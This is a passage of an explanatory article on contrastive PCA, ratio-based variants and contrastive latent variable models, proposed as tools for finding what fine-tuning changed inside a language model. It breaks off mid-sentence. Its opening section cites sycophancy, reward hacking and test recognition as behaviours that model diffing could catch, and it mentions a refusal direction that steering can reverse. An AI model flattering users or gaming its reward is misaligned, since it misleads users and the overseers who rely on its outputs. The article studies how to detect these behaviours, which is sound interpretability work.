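# Contrastive PCA and contrastive latent variable models for finding what fine-tuning changed in a neural network

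## What is contrastive analysis, and why try it on fine-tuned models?

Contrastive analysis is the search for structure that is stronger in one dataset than in another. It compares a target dataset, which may contain something new, with a background dataset, which contains the structure to discount. For example, a cancer researcher might use gene measurements from patients as the target and the same measurements from healthy people as the background. The two best-known tools are contrastive PCA (cPCA), a variant of principal component analysis, and contrastive latent variable models, which describe data through hidden factors, some common to both datasets and some present only in the target. Researchers developed both tools largely on biomedical data. A language model also yields two datasets, one from before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific body of text) and one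 from after. The same tools might identify what the training changed, but few people have tested this directly.

### Changes nobody thought to test for

Developers usually check a fine-tuned chatbot before release by running a fixed set of evaluations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that an evaluation detects only what its designers set out to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest, as a hypothetical, that comparing the internals of the old and new versions could have revealed the flattery before release. They liken this to version control, where a programmer reviewing an update reads only the lines that changed.

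This kind of comparison is called model diffing, the study of what differs inside two versions of a model. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used it in the safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour linked to the model's recognition of tests emerged over training. Fine-tuning is a natural place to look because many worrying habits arise there, including sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers had compared networks long before this, but mostly with overall similarity scores, which don't show which concept is new.

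### What PCA returns, and why it is mostly old

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer uses the current lists to compute an update for each list, then adds it to that list. A token's list after a given layer is its activation at that layer. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, each list has 768 numbers, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A modest number of articles gives many thousands of these points.

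Directions in this space can have meaning. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a direction that researchers have found for refusal. Pushing a chat model's activations along it can make the model refuse a request, and pushing them the opposite way can make it comply. They add that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

We can measure how far a cloud of points spreads along a direction v by projecting each point onto v, which gives one number per point, and taking the variance of those numbers. For any v of length one, this variance is vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary together. Ordinary PCA finds the v with the largest variance, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found.

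Suppose a long, thin cloud of points on a map has variance 100 from west to east and 1 from south to north. A second cloud is just as long but slightly wider, with variances of 100 and 4. PCA on the second cloud returns west–east as the first component because it accounts for 96% of the variance, but the two clouds differ only along south–north. Subtracting the first cloud's variances from the second's leaves 0 for west–east and 3 for south–north.

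A fine-tuned model's activations probably resemble the fatter cloud. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing that pretraining took, and *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares models through their output probabilities, starts from the hypothesis that the resulting changes are subtle and mostly reweight existing behaviour. Measurements of activations fit this hypothesis. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which covers four fine-tuning tasks, the activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.960 with their originals throughout (a value of 1 would mean no change of direction). Even at 0.96, though, the part of the new activation at right angles to the old one is 28% as long as the activation itself. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds some theoretical support. It describes a regime, explored in ResNets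 rather than language models, in which a network inherits from pretraining nearly all the dimensions it uses after fine-tuning.

Old structure can also win by sheer size. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures for Pythia-160M, computed from 65,705 activations on 88 articles. In layers 3 to 5 the first principal component alone accounts for about 93% of the variance, and the next one for less than 1%. In copies of the network with random weights and no training, the first component stays below 5%, so the lopsidedness comes from training. The likely cause is a handful of enormous values. By the usual definition, which *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats, a model has massive activations if its largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median; such values sit in a few fixed coordinates and on particular types of token.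 Anyone who fine-tuned this model lightly and ran PCA on those layers would almost surely get the same giant direction back first, and whatever the fine-tuning did would have to show up somewhere in the other 7%. (The problem is much milder at the very end of the network, where a normalisation step brings the first component down to 6%.)

PCA has other weaknesses that a background dataset does not fix. Barez and colleagues observe that much of the interesting information in a network depends on context and does not have high variance overall. They also observe that PCA forces its directions to be at right angles, while the underlying concepts may overlap. Contrastive PCA still ranks directions by variance and keeps them at right angles.

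### Leukaemia cells, mice and Mexican ancestry

Biologists ran into the same obstacle earlier. Gene measurements from cancer patients often vary more with sex and ethnicity than with cancer subtype, so PCA on the patients finds demographic differences. In *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed adding data from healthy people of similar background, who share the demographic variation but don't have cancer, and looking for directions in which the patients vary a lot and the healthy people vary little. They tried this on several datasets. The sample sizes below come from the preprint, Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*.

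The leukaemia experiment used 7,898 bone marrow cells taken from a patient before and after a stem-cell transplant. The data recorded the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, and the team kept the 500 that varied most relative to their mean. In PCA, the before and after cells overlapped, presumably because marrow contains many kinds of cell and the differences between kinds are larger than the effect of the transplant. With 1,985 cells from a healthy donor as the background, cPCA separated the two samples. The team then added a second patient, which brought the target to 12,399 cells in four samples. PCA again failed to separate them, while cPCA separated at least three of the four much better. The remaining overlap suggested that the two patients' cells were more alike after the transplant than before, which Abid and colleagues offer as a hypothesis to test.

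In the mouse experiment, the target was 270 sets of measurements of 77 proteins from mice that had received shock therapy. Some of the mice had Down Syndrome, but the data given to the algorithm did not identify them. PCA showed no clear grouping. When cPCA contrasted the target with 135 measurements from mice that had received no shocks, it produced two groups, one of mice without the syndrome and one mostly of mice with it. Eight other dimension-reduction techniques did worse. The contrast with unshocked mice removed ordinary variation and revealed a division within the shocked mice, but it did not show what shock therapy does to proteins.

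For ancestry, the target was genetic data from 241 people in five Mexican states. PCA on such data mostly recovers each person's proportion of European and Native American descent, so geneticists who want finer geographic detail have had to remove the European-derived variants by hand. With a background of 507 people from Mexico and Europe, cPCA placed people from the same state closer together. The two groups it placed furthest apart, Sonorans and the Maya of Yucatán, are also the furthest apart geographically. The researchers thought a background of Native Americans and Europeans might have worked better, but they had no such data.

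A test with synthetic images suggested that cPCA can tolerate an imperfect background dataset. The images were handwritten zeros and ones pasted onto photographs of grass. cPCA separated the digits, while PCA picked up only the grass. Photographs of the sky worked about as well as photographs of grass as the background dataset. The background's covariance has to resemble that of the unwanted structure, but it doesn't have to match exactly.

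The researchers already knew the answers to these demonstration problems, and the evidence is largely visual. cPCA's contrast parameter sets how heavily background variance counts against a direction. In the preprint, the team ran each experiment at three automatically chosen values of this parameter, showed the plot for one and put the complete results in an appendix. Someone without the labels would have had to judge by eye which plot was informative. The method also gives no p-values, and Abid and colleagues say its patterns need separate validation.

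### An older subtraction, and a confusing name

James Zou, one of the four researchers behind cPCA, had already worked on the underlying idea in *Contrastive Learning Using Spectral Methods* (2013), a paper with Hsu and colleagues on finding the topics peculiar to one collection of documents. The model assumes that some topics occur only in the target collection, some only in the background and some in both. The method estimates how often pairs and triples of words occur together in each collection, then subtracts a multiple of the background's estimates from the target's. These estimates are "moments" of the data and play the role that covariance plays in cPCA. If the multiple is large enough, every topic in the background ends up with a weight of zero or less, while topics found only in the target keep their full positive weight.

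They tried it on a corpus of about 800,000 news articles. Topics learned from articles about the United States alone were mostly about markets and trade. When they subtracted a background of economics articles, the top topics became basketball and scientific research. Fifty background documents were enough to recover topics specific to the United States, though far too few to model economics news itself. In *Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, a review of this family of methods, Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat this work as an early prototype of cPCA.

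The 2013 paper called the approach "contrastive learning", and some later papers still use the term. *Contrastive multiple correspondence analysis (cMCA)*, which adapts cPCA to survey data on political parties, is one example. In machine learning today, the phrase usually means training a network to produce similar activations for matching items, such as two crops of one photograph, and dissimilar activations for unrelated items. Contrastive analysis compares two sets of existing measurements and doesn't train such a network.

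In work on language models, "contrastive" can also refer to a different method, which uses contrastive prompt pairs. To find the refusal direction, for instance, a researcher collects prompts that a model refuses and similar prompts that it answers, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Barez and colleagues describe this as a standard recipe for steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. This method compares averages, usually inside a single model, and the researcher has to name the behaviour in advance. cPCA compares variances and doesn't require the user to know what to look for, which makes it useful to a developer worried about surprises.

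### Fine-tuning as a treatment

Abid and colleagues list useful choices of background, including data from before a treatment, to compare with data from after it, and data from time zero, to compare with data from a later time. In fine-tuning, the treatment is the extra training, the background is the activations of the base model (the network before that training), and the target is the activations of the fine-tuned model.

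None of the experiments above uses exactly that layout. The leukaemia study sounds closest, but its target included cells from both before and after the transplant, and its background came from a third party. The mouse study compared treated mice with a separate group of untreated mice. These experiments therefore support the general idea of discounting known variation, but they give less direct support to the before-and-after comparison that fine-tuning calls for.

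A researcher can also run the same text through both versions of a language model and match the activations token by token, a kind of pairing that is rarely possible in biology. cPCA does not use this pairing, because it needs only the two covariance matrices. Hawke and colleagues note that methods in this family do not assume paired data.

The researcher must still choose the text, and that choice can determine whether there is any difference to find. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Google's Gemma-2-9B with the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The two models produced similar activations at every depth on ordinary web text, but their later layers diverged on instructions. A background and target built from web pages alone might therefore miss most of what the fine-tuning changed.

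If cPCA works on fine-tuned models as it did in the mouse experiment, it would find a direction in the fine-tuned model's activations that separates, say, the requests the model has newly learned to refuse from the rest. The base model's activations on the same requests would hardly vary along that direction. cPCA would miss a change that shifted every activation by the same amount, because it subtracts each dataset's own mean before comparing them.

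## How does contrastive PCA pick out a direction?

cPCA scores each direction by its variance in the target dataset minus a multiple of its variance in the background dataset, and it returns the directions with the highest scores. The multiple is the contrast parameter, α. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing α, because different values can give quite different answers from the same data. Several later methods do without α, but they still have to settle somehow whether a large change in a strong direction counts for more than a small change in a faint one.

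### The algorithm

Applied to one layer's activations from a fine-tuned model (the target) and its base model (the background), the algorithm of Abid and colleagues has five steps:

1. Centre each dataset by subtracting its own mean from every point.
2. Compute the two covariance matrices, C_X for the target and C_Y for the background. For Pythia-160M each is a table of 768 by 768 numbers.
3. Choose a value of α, zero or more, and form the matrix C_X − αC_Y.
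4. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues, usually the top two. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the factor.)
5. Project the target data onto those eigenvectors and look at the plot.

The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, so the score is vᵀ(C_X − αC_Y)v. The score is highest when v is the eigenvector of C_X − αC_Y with the largest eigenvalue, and it then equals that eigenvalue. PCA finds its first component the same way, using C_X alone. In both methods, the later components are the eigenvectors with the next largest eigenvalues.

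Contrastive PCA takes about as much computation as ordinary PCA. The two datasets can differ in size because each covariance matrix is computed from only one of them. Under mild assumptions, Abid and colleagues show that the error in the estimated direction scales as √(d/min(n, m)), where d is the number of coordinates and n and m are the sizes of the datasets. The smaller dataset therefore limits the precision, and quadrupling the size of both datasets halves the error.

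### Three directions, three answers

Suppose the data's coordinates along three orthogonal directions, A, B and C, are uncorrelated in both datasets. A is a very high-variance direction inherited from pretraining, like the one that dominates Pythia's middle layers. B is the direction of the change the researcher hopes to find. C is a low-variance direction that the base model hardly used.

| Direction | Target variance | Background variance | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 2 | Score at α = 10 |
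|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 98 | 100 | −96 | −880 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 | −4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.4 |

At α = 0, cPCA ignores the background and is just PCA on the target, so it picks A. A's score is 100 − 98α and B's is 6 − α, which are equal at α = 94/97, or about 0.97. Above that, cPCA picks B until α reaches about 5.6, where B's score falls below C's, and it picks C from there on. A blend of these directions never scores higher than the best of them, because its score is a weighted average of theirs.

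So if B is the change that matters, only values of α between about 0.97 and 5.6 put it first. Picking C isn't obviously a mistake, though, because its variance grew fiftyfold, against sixfold for B. C might be an important behaviour that shows up faintly at this layer, or a small fluctuation with no effect on anything the model writes, and we can't tell which from the two covariance matrices.

As α grows without limit, the penalty on background variance swamps everything else. cPCA then throws out every direction in which the background varies at all and runs PCA on whatever is left. If the background varies at least a little in every direction, cPCA drifts towards the one where it varies least. (Those are also the directions that a small sample estimates worst.)

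A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning weakened a direction. At α = 2, A scores −96 even though its variance rose slightly. *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in simulated data, where, with α above 1, the directions with the most variance had negative scores although nothing about them had changed. To find what fine-tuning shrank, a researcher can swap the datasets and run cPCA again.

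### Why α = 1 often isn't enough

If the target data contain the old structure plus a new signal uncorrelated with it, and the background data contain only the old structure, then C_X − C_Y is exactly the covariance of the new signal. This makes α = 1 seem like the natural choice. Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, but add that cPCA often works better in practice with α > 1. They knew of no theory that explained why.

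de Oliveira and colleagues have an explanation, which is sampling error. A variance estimated from a finite sample is off by an amount proportional to the variance itself, so the biggest directions have the biggest errors. In the example, suppose each dataset has 1,000 independent, normally distributed points. The true gap between A's two variances is 2, but the estimate of that gap has a standard error of about 6. B's gap is 5. Plain subtraction would therefore put A ahead of B roughly one time in three, by luck. At α = 2, A starts 100 points behind B and an error of that size can't rescue it.

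The result can be sensitive to the choice of α. De Oliveira and colleagues simulated data with 100 directions, where the target had extra variance in only the 71st and 72nd largest. With 1,000 samples, contrastive PCA recovered both directions at α = 2. In another simulation, it gave the right answer at α = 2.6 but wrong answers at 2.2 and 3.0.

### What the theorem guarantees

Abid and colleagues call one direction more contrastive than another if its target variance is at least as high and its background variance is at least as low, with at least one of the two strictly better. A direction is most contrastive if no other direction is more contrastive than it. A, B and C all qualify because, among them, a direction with lower target variance also has lower background variance. Abid and colleagues prove that the top components cPCA returns across all positive values of α are exactly the most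 contrastive directions.

One half of the proof shows that if v has the highest score at some α, no direction is more contrastive than v. A direction with more target variance and no more background variance, or with less background variance and no less target variance, would have a higher score.

The other half of the argument must show that every most contrastive direction comes first for some α. Suppose that one never does, and take its nearest neighbours on either side that do. Abid and colleagues show that both neighbours have the top score at one particular α. They are then eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, so every blend of them also has the top score. Some of those blends have variances between the neighbours' variances, which contradicts the assumption that no direction between the neighbours ever comes first.

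There is also a picture. Plot every direction as a point, with target variance running across the page and background variance running up it. The most contrastive directions form the lower-right edge of the resulting cloud, and cPCA picks the point where a line of slope 1/α touches that edge. PCA's answer is at the right-hand end. As α rises, the point slides down and to the left, towards less background variance. (The text of the 2018 paper has it travelling the other way, which contradicts the paper's own account of α = 0.)

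The theorem guarantees that B comes first for some α, but it doesn't determine which α, and it doesn't guarantee that whatever fine-tuning changed is among the most contrastive directions. For example, a fourth direction, D, could have target variance 3 and background variance 0.7. Neither B nor C alone is more contrastive than D, but a blend of B and C with the same target variance has a background variance of only about 0.46, so D never comes first. D comes second, behind B, for α between about 1 and 3.6, which is a good reason to look at more than one component.

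### Forty values and a few plots

Abid and colleagues' algorithm tries 40 values of α between 0.1 and 1,000, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the user doesn't have to guess one. For each value, it records the subspace spanned by the top components (with two components, a plane). It then measures how similar each pair of subspaces is by multiplying the cosines of the angles between them. The result is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if one contains a direction perpendicular to the whole of the other. A standard clustering method sorts the subspaces into a few groups, and the user sees one plot per group, made from its most typical subspace.

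In the three-direction example, with a single component, 10 of the 40 values return A, 8 return B and 22 return C. The clustering would easily find these three groups, so B would get its own plot. The procedure therefore works well here if the user asks for three plots and recognises the right one.

Plots made with different values of α can each show real structure in the same data. Abid and colleagues built a dataset of 400 points in four subgroups. One set of ten coordinates splits the subgroups into two pairs, and another set of ten splits them into two different pairs. A fairly low α revealed the first split, a higher α revealed the second, and a value in between separated all four subgroups.

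cPCA can also produce clean clusters that don't reflect what is new in the target data. De Oliveira and colleagues used photographs of happy and angry faces as the target and neutral photographs of the same people as the background, so the new structure was the expression. The automatic procedure suggested α = 0.2 and α = 1.7. At 1.7, cPCA separated happy faces from angry ones, but at 0.2 it separated the faces by skin colour, which ought to vary equally in both datasets because they show the same people. The skin-colour clusters were cleaner, so an analyst without labels could easily have preferred them. The same could happen with a fine-tuned model, where a distinction the model already made before fine-tuning, such as code versus prose, might produce very clean clusters.

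The number of components also affects which α values the procedure returns. On recordings of rat neurons, de Oliveira and colleagues first asked for all 48 dimensions, and the procedure returned α values of 0.4 and 942.7, neither of which showed anything recognisable. When they asked for two components, one of the returned values was 1.43, which worked. The failure with 48 components is expected, because they span the whole 48-dimensional space whatever α is, so all the subspaces are identical and there are no differences for the clustering to use.

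*Network Comparison with Interpretable Contrastive Network Representation Learning* (Fujiwara, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) suggests checking the result by plotting the background data along the chosen components too. If cPCA has found something specific to the target, the background points should cluster near the centre while the target points spread out. In the faces example, this check would probably have revealed the problem with the skin-colour plot.

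Researchers are still proposing ways to set α. *Disentangling Shared and Target-Enriched Topics via Background-Contrastive Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2026) describes a related method that breaks data into non-negative parts. It searches over a range of α, compares how well the model fits the target with how badly it fits the background, and discards values at which the solution collapses. The user doesn't have to judge plots, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that the method has found the change the user cares about.

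### Dividing instead of subtracting

Dividing the target variance by the background variance removes α. *DPCA* (2017) proposed this under the name discriminative PCA. *Efficient Image Splicing Localization via Contrastive Feature Extraction* (Salloum and Kuo, 2019) derived the same ratio from a statistical test for whether a batch of data contains any of the new structure, and used it to detect the edges of objects pasted into photographs.

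The direction v with the largest ratio of target variance to background variance solves the generalised eigenvalue problem C_Xv = λC_Yv, where λ is that ratio. You can think of this as stretching and squeezing the space until the background has variance 1 in every direction, then running ordinary PCA on the target in the reshaped space. This takes one computation, with no parameter to sweep.

Salloum and Kuo illustrate the advantage with a needle in a haystack. One strong direction dominates both datasets, the background also has a little noise in every direction, and the target has one weak new direction. The ratio finds the new direction at once. cPCA finds it too, but only after α is large enough to cancel the strong one. (They also write that cPCA goes back to the strong direction as α tends to infinity, but by their own formula the new direction stays on top.)

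That example has only one thing to find. The ratios for A, B and C are 1.02, 6 and 50, so maximizing the ratio selects C, and a researcher looking for B has no parameter to adjust.

The ratio method is cPCA with one particular α, which Fujiwara and colleagues find iteratively. Their algorithm runs cPCA, computes the variance ratio of the result, uses that ratio as the next α, and repeats until the result stops changing. In the example, cPCA picks A at α = 0. A's ratio is 1.02, and at α = 1.02 cPCA picks B. B's ratio is 6, and at α = 6 cPCA picks C. C's ratio is 50, and at α = 50 cPCA picks C again, so the algorithm stops.

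Generalised contrastive PCA, which de Oliveira and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the difference between the two variances by their sum. The scores run from −1, for a direction in which only the background varies, to 1, for a direction in which only the target does. A scores 0.01, B 0.71 and C 0.96. C again scores highest because the new score is (r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the variance ratio, and this always rises when r does. The two methods also give the same full set of components, unless the user forces the components to be at right angles.

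The new score has practical advantages. It treats the datasets symmetrically, so a single run produces a list with the directions that fine-tuning strengthened at one end and those it weakened at the other. Its components needn't be at right angles, which may suit a network whose concepts overlap. Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025) count this as a strength in their formal comment, *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition*, because requiring right angles makes each later component depend on the earlier ones. In *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets"*, de Oliveira and Sjulson (2025) agree for the study of individual components, but generally prefer right angles for compressing data. They also accept that the calculation is a generalised eigenvalue problem, like those used in several older methods.

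One of their experiments has a before-and-after design similar to that of fine-tuning. The target was activity in a group of rat neurons after the rats had run along a track, and the background was activity in the same neurons beforehand. The researchers projected the neurons' activity during the runs onto the top contrastive components. The start of the track, the end, and the place where the rats got an unpleasant puff of air appeared in separate regions, much as they did with PCA on the running data itself. PCA on the before or after recordings alone didn't show this. So contrastive PCA found a trace of a specific experience without using any data recorded during it. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, although the researchers judged the resemblance between the two projections by eye.

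de Oliveira and colleagues present their method as giving unique, correct solutions. Unique is fair. Whether the solution is correct depends on the question, because the method looks for the direction whose variance grew by the largest factor, whereas plain subtraction looks for the one that gained the most variance. In their simulation the target had extra variance only in the two planted directions, so the largest proportional change was the right answer by construction. A fine-tuned model may well have changed in many directions at once, some strong and some faint.

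### The constant in the denominator

Dividing by the background variance gives a huge ratio in any direction where the background has almost no variance. This happens when there are fewer samples than coordinates, or when coordinates are strongly correlated. To prevent it, Salloum and Kuo add a small constant to the background variance in every direction, as do Fujiwara and colleagues, whose default is 0.001. De Oliveira and colleagues instead drop the directions in which the combined data have almost no variance.

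The constant, δ, can change which direction is chosen. When δ is added to the background variances of A, B and C, C still has the largest ratio if δ is below 0.08. B has the largest from 0.08 to about 5.2, and A has the largest above that. A large enough δ makes differences in background variance negligible, which leaves ordinary PCA. Raising δ therefore works like lowering α.

Golkar and colleagues turn this into a method called cPCA*. Its parameter β runs from 0, which gives PCA, to 1, which gives the pure ratio. In between, it has the same effect as adding a constant of (1 − β)/β to the background. In the example, cPCA* picks B for any β between about 0.16 and 0.93. If we map α onto a scale from 0 to 1, as Golkar and colleagues do, cPCA picks B only between about 0.49 and 0.85. In their experiments on an artificial dataset, handwritten digits over photographs and the mouse proteins, cPCA*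 also separated the known groups with over 90% accuracy across a wider range of settings than cPCA did. Because its setting is hard to get badly wrong, cPCA* may be more useful than a method with no setting for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

### A cap on background variance

*Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (Tu, Foss and Zhao, 2021) presents another method, unique component analysis, which looks for the direction with the most target variance among those whose background variance is at most 1. The algorithm finds the λ that minimises λ plus the largest eigenvalue of C_X − λC_Y, then returns the eigenvectors of that matrix. This is cPCA with α automatically set to that λ.

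The effect of the cap of 1 depends on the units of the data. With the variances in the table, unique component analysis picks B, whose background variance is exactly 1. If we record the same data in units a tenth of the size, every variance grows a hundredfold. B's background variance is then 100, C's is 1, and the method picks C.

Tu and colleagues avoid this dependence by first scaling every coordinate to variance 1 in every dataset. But if A, B and C are themselves the measured coordinates, this sets all six variances to 1 and erases the change. The method can then detect only changes in how coordinates vary together. Fujiwara and colleagues recommend scaling the two datasets jointly when differences in absolute size matter. In the example, with datasets of equal size and equal means, joint scaling gives target variances of about 1.01 for A, 1.71 for B and 1.96 for C. All three background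 variances are then below 1, so the cap has no effect, and this choice of scaling leads the method to pick C.

The method's main advantage is that it accepts several backgrounds, each with its own cap and λ. Abid and colleagues had suggested pooling them into one dataset, but pooling averages the variances. If a direction has variance 10 in one background and none in nine others of the same size and mean, the pooled variance is 1, so the direction passes the pooled cap even though it would fail the first background's own cap. Tu and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces, looking for what distinguishes fear, with six other emotions as backgrounds. They report better results than cPCA gave with any single background or with a pooled one. Chen, Wang and Giannakis had already extended the ratio method to several backgrounds in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Discriminative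 Analytics of Multiple Datasets* (2018). For fine-tuning, a researcher could use the base model as one background and a copy fine-tuned on unrelated text as another, to discount changes that almost any further training would make.

The methods also give different results on real data. Salloum and Kuo report that their ratio found the interesting structure in the datasets they reused from the original cPCA work, including the mouse protein data. Tu and colleagues ran their own version of the mouse analysis and found that the ratio separated the two groups of mice less well than either cPCA or unique component analysis.

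### Curved structure

Every method so far is linear. Kernel cPCA, which Abid and colleagues also proposed, first adds new coordinates to the data, such as squares and products of the old ones, and then searches for directions in the expanded space. It separated two subgroups in a toy example with ten coordinates, where ordinary cPCA found the right plane but no straight line in that plane separated them.

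Abid and colleagues admit that this is often hard to make work in practice. The expanded space usually contains many directions in which the background doesn't vary. cPCA doesn't penalize those directions, so subtracting the background removes very little. The calculation also needs a table with an entry for every pair of data points. For two models with 65,705 activations each, as in the Pythia measurements, the table has about 17 billion entries.

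## How do contrastive latent variable models separate shared from new structure?

cPCA scores directions without any account of how the data came about. A contrastive latent variable model (cLVM) starts with such an account. It assumes that a few hidden factors generate both datasets and that the target has some extra factors that the background lacks. Fitting the model to both datasets at once then gives an estimate of those extra factors. The simplest versions are linear, like cPCA, and others use neural networks.

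### Shared factors and salient factors

Severson, Ghosh and Ng (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning with Contrastive Latent Variable Models*, write every data point as a sum:

- Target: x = Sz + Wt + μ_x + noise
- Background: y = Sz + μ_y + noise

Suppose each point is an activation of 768 numbers. The vector z holds the shared factors, perhaps 20 numbers, and differs from point to point. S is a matrix with 768 rows and 20 columns, where each column is a direction and the matching entry of z determines how far the point lies along it. W and t work the same way for the salient factors, which only the target has. The two datasets have separate means, μ_x and μ_y. The noise is independent in every coordinate and has variance σ² throughout. In the basic version, the entries of z and t are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the columns of S and W determine how much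 each factor makes the data vary.

For a fine-tuned model and its base model, S would hold what both versions represent, such as the language or topic of the text. W would hold what fine-tuning added, and t would measure how strongly each addition shows up on a given token. A researcher could read the tokens where a salient factor is highest and try to name that factor. The mean shift, which cPCA discards, would appear separately as μ_x − μ_y.

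Because z, t and the noise are independent, their contributions to the covariance simply add up. The covariance of Sz is S times the covariance of z times Sᵀ. The covariance of z is the identity matrix I, so this is SSᵀ. The same reasoning gives WWᵀ for the salient part. The two covariance matrices are therefore:

- Target: SSᵀ + WWᵀ + σ²I
- Background: SSᵀ + σ²I

Fitting the model means finding the S, W, means and σ² that make the observed data most probable. Suppose a direction that only the target uses ended up in S. The model would then predict that the background varies along it too, and the fit would suffer because the background doesn't. Now suppose W held a direction that both datasets use equally. S would still need that direction to explain the background, so the column of W would be wasted. The best fit therefore tends to reserve W for what only the target has. (It is only a tendency,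 since new structure can leak into the shared factors, and rotating the columns of W among themselves leaves the fit unchanged.)

### Each matrix is fitted to what the other leaves over

Severson and colleagues explain the basic model through an algorithm called expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps:

1. Hold S and W fixed, and estimate the factors behind each data point.
2. Hold those estimates fixed, and refit S and W.

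To refit W, the algorithm takes each target point, subtracts the mean and the estimated shared part Sz, and looks for the W that best predicts the remainder from t. To refit S, it subtracts Wt from the target points, adds the background points, and looks for the S that best predicts all of them from z. (The paper's appendix has a plus sign where W's update should subtract the shared part, but the equation in the main text has it right.)

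If S and W are at right angles, the update for W is almost the same as in probabilistic PCA, which models the data as a few factors plus noise. The only difference is an extra matrix, I − S(σ²I + SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀ. When the noise is small, multiplying by this matrix removes nearly everything along the columns of S.

Severson and colleagues assume here that W is orthogonal to S only to make the equations easier to interpret. Imposing this constraint when fitting real data could be a mistake, because fine-tuning may strengthen a direction that the base model already used, and W couldn't represent that change if it had to be orthogonal to S.

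Severson and colleagues also liken their model's removal of shared directions to what cPCA does as α goes to infinity. They are comparing steps of the algorithms, not the final answers, so their comparison is compatible with the finding of Li, Jones and Engelhardt (2021), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, that there is "no clear link" between the two methods even as the noise shrinks to zero.

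The cLVM is more closely related to the methods that divide one variance by the other. If S and σ² are fixed, the best W is built from the directions with the largest ratio of target variance to the background variance that the model predicts, SSᵀ + σ²I. The noise variance σ² therefore works like the constant δ that the ratio methods add to the background, except that the cLVM estimates σ² from the data.

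### The number of factors replaces α

The cLVM has no contrast parameter, but the user has to choose how many factors of each kind to allow, and this choice can change the answer just as much. In the earlier example, direction A has a variance of 100 in the target and 98 in the background, B has 6 and 1, and C has 0.5 and 0.01. We assume the two datasets are the same size.

With one shared and one salient factor, the best fit uses S for A and W for B. The noise has to account for the remaining variance, including B's background variance of 1, so σ² is about 0.5. C's target variance is also 0.5, so the model treats C as noise.

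With two shared factors and one salient factor, the best fit uses S for A and B, and W for C. S gives B a variance of 3.5 in both datasets, midway between its actual variances of 6 in the target and 1 in the background. The noise term now covers only C's background variance, so σ² falls to 0.01. W captures C because C's variance is 50 times as large in the target, but it misses B's sixfold growth, which the shared factors absorb. With two shared and two salient factors, W captures both B and C.

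Someone looking for B could therefore lose it by allowing one more shared factor and get it back by allowing one more salient factor. It seems safer to allow several salient factors and inspect them all. Severson and colleagues generally recommend two, but their reason is that two are easy to plot.

The number of shared factors can be set automatically. The user allows many columns in S and places an automatic relevance determination prior on them, which shrinks unneeded columns towards zero. On the leukaemia data from the cPCA experiments, this prior left S with over 100 fewer non-zero columns than the ordinary fit. The salient factors still separated pre-transplant cells from post-transplant cells, in a plot much like cPCA's. The user doesn't have to choose a number, but the prior then determines which weak shared directions are treated as noise, and in this example that affected over 100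 columns.

### Missing values, outliers and irrelevant measurements

A probabilistic model can handle a missing measurement by treating it as another unknown. Severson and colleagues tested this on the mouse protein data, using a cLVM with two shared and two salient factors. About 1.6% of the values were already missing, and they deleted more of the target data until 25%, 50% and then 75% was missing. cPCA can't handle missing values, so they replaced each one with an average. Both methods separated the mice with and without Down Syndrome in the original data, but the cLVM separated them better as more data was removed. They showed this with density plots and gave no numerical score. The ability to handle missing data is of little use for activations, because a researcher can record every value.

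Protection against outliers may be more useful. The basic cLVM assumes normally distributed noise, so a few extreme points can distort the fit. The robust version uses a Student's t distribution, which allows for occasional extreme values. In tests on two synthetic datasets with 20 outliers added to each, the robust version came closer than the basic one to the factors found without outliers. Massive activations in a language model might distort the fit in a similar way, although they follow a regular pattern and the synthetic outliers were random.

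A sparse version pushes whole rows of W to zero, so that the salient factors involve only some of the measurements. Severson and colleagues applied it to 23 readings from body sensors, with people cycling or squatting as the target and people lying still as the background. The salient factors separated the two activities without using any of the six magnetometer readings. The researchers chose the strength of the sparsity penalty by trying different values and looking at the results, so this version again relies on judging plots by eye. On activations, a sparse W would identify particular coordinates, which would be useful if fine-tuning had changed only a few of them but misleading if it had changed every coordinate a little.

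### A ratio of likelihoods

Li and colleagues wanted a probabilistic model that does reproduce cPCA. Their method, probabilistic contrastive PCA (PCPCA), doesn't split the factors into shared and salient. It uses a single matrix W for both datasets and looks for the W and σ² that make the target probable and the background improbable. It does this by maximizing

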